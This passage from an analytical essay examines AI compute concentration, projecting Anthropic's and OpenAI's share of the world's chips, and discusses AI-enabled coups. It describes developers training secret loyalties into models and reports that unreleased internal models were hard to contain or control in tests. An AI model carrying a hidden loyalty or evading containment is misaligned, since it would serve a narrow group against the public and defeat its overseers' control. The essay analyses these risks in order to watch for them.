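Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe how people could use AI to seize power even if no one company leaves all others behind. People who seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and other helpers, any of whom might refuse. If AI systems did that work, leaders could make the systems loyal only to them. People inside an AI project could also train a secret loyalty into its models, or keep the most dangerous abilities for their own use.

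On this view, Elm may be more worrying than Fir. Elm's models do 27 units of work for other people, and a hidden loyalty in those models would be present wherever they were used, including in offices where people believed they controlled them. Customers choose a model's tasks but know little about what its developer trained it to do.

Inference shares are a weak guide here mainly because where AI is used matters more than how much it is used. A developer with 2% of the world's tokens that supplied every model used by an army could be far more dangerous than one with 40% whose models mostly answered shopping questions. A secret loyalty would also have to go unnoticed by the developer's staff and by customers who test the models. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. To judge whether a government has done so, one would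 need separate shares for its army, police and ministries, and the world total would be of little use.

### From 20% to 80% in five years

If neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a dominant share yet, how soon could they? Epoch AI estimated that together they had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Its illustration starts them at 20% and has them quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples. Their share is then multiplied by 4/3 each year:

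share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

| Year | Two developers | World | Their share | Their part of the year's new computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 20% | |
| 1 | 80 | 300 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 320 | 900 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 1,280 | 2,700 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 5,120 | 8,100 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 20,480 | 24,300 | 84% | 95% |

The share doubles in about 2.4 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 2.5, and exceeds 80% within five years. In the sixth year, the two developers would need 81,920 units, but the whole world would have only 72,900, so the pattern could not continue.

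It might break much sooner, because by the fifth year they would have to get 95% of all new computing power. Google and Meta want chips for their own products, and long-term contracts already commit much of the cloud supply to other customers. A developer can buy out such a contract or lease a rival's data centre, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, but probably at a high price.

The projection is also very sensitive to the growth rates. Epoch AI has since found that the world's AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the two developers still quadrupled their computing power each year, their share would reach 80% in a little over three years. If they only tripled it each year, their share would take 4.8 years to double and would be about 41% after five. Spending can't be used to tell which growth rate is closer to the truth, because rental prices had risen and the developers' bills were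 growing faster than their supply of chips.

Once the two developers had most of the world's chips, they could grow only as fast as chip makers and builders expanded the total. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. To keep quadrupling computing power each year from there, the industry would have to more than double its annual spending every year, even allowing for better chips. If spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks growth like that would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy.

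This limit would slow the two developers without reducing their share. They could keep 80% of a total that was growing slowly, and better chips and methods would still improve their models. If the two companies were equal, each would have about 42% of the world's computing power, and a local takeoff would require one of them to pull away from the other.

### Changes to watch

The most recent evidence concerns models that the public can't use. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than anything they had released. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models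 for internal use only. Some thought the companies should stop training new models altogether.

OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back. Mills does not quantify how far ahead the internal models are. These models' results in mathematics, including Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, suggest a substantial gap, though only in some kinds of work.

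If developers did keep their best models for internal use, their market shares could be badly misleading. If open-weight models stayed three months behind, as measured in early December, they would match the best released models by about March 2027. Customers would then have less reason to pay for closed models, and the leading developers' share of the world's inference might fall while their internal lead grew. Falling sales would eventually make it harder for them to pay for chips, but a takeoff could happen before then.

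An internal share can mislead too. If customers left Elm and its customer work fell from 27 units to 12, its internal share would double from 10% to 20% even though no more chips were doing research. Analysts therefore need to track the number of chips as well as the percentage. Likewise, a growing number of independent hosts proves little if they all rent from the same few owners or share a small part of the work.

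| Change to watch | What would point towards a local takeoff | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal share of inference | One developer runs many more chips for its own research while its rivals don't | 9% to 38% at OpenAI at the end of 2025 |
| Speed of reallocation | A developer moves a large part of its customers' chips to research within weeks | OpenAI cut the chips for one kind of training by 59% in a week of August 2026, but mostly gave them to similar training |
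| Gap between released and unreleased models | The gap grows to many months, or a developer stops releasing its best models | Mills reports a large gap at both Anthropic and OpenAI, without a measurement |
| Share held by independent hosts | Hosts that need no developer's permission lose chips and customers, or their models fall further behind | No world figure exists; on OpenRouter, other hosts probably ran over half of the work done by DeepSeek's models in November 2026 |
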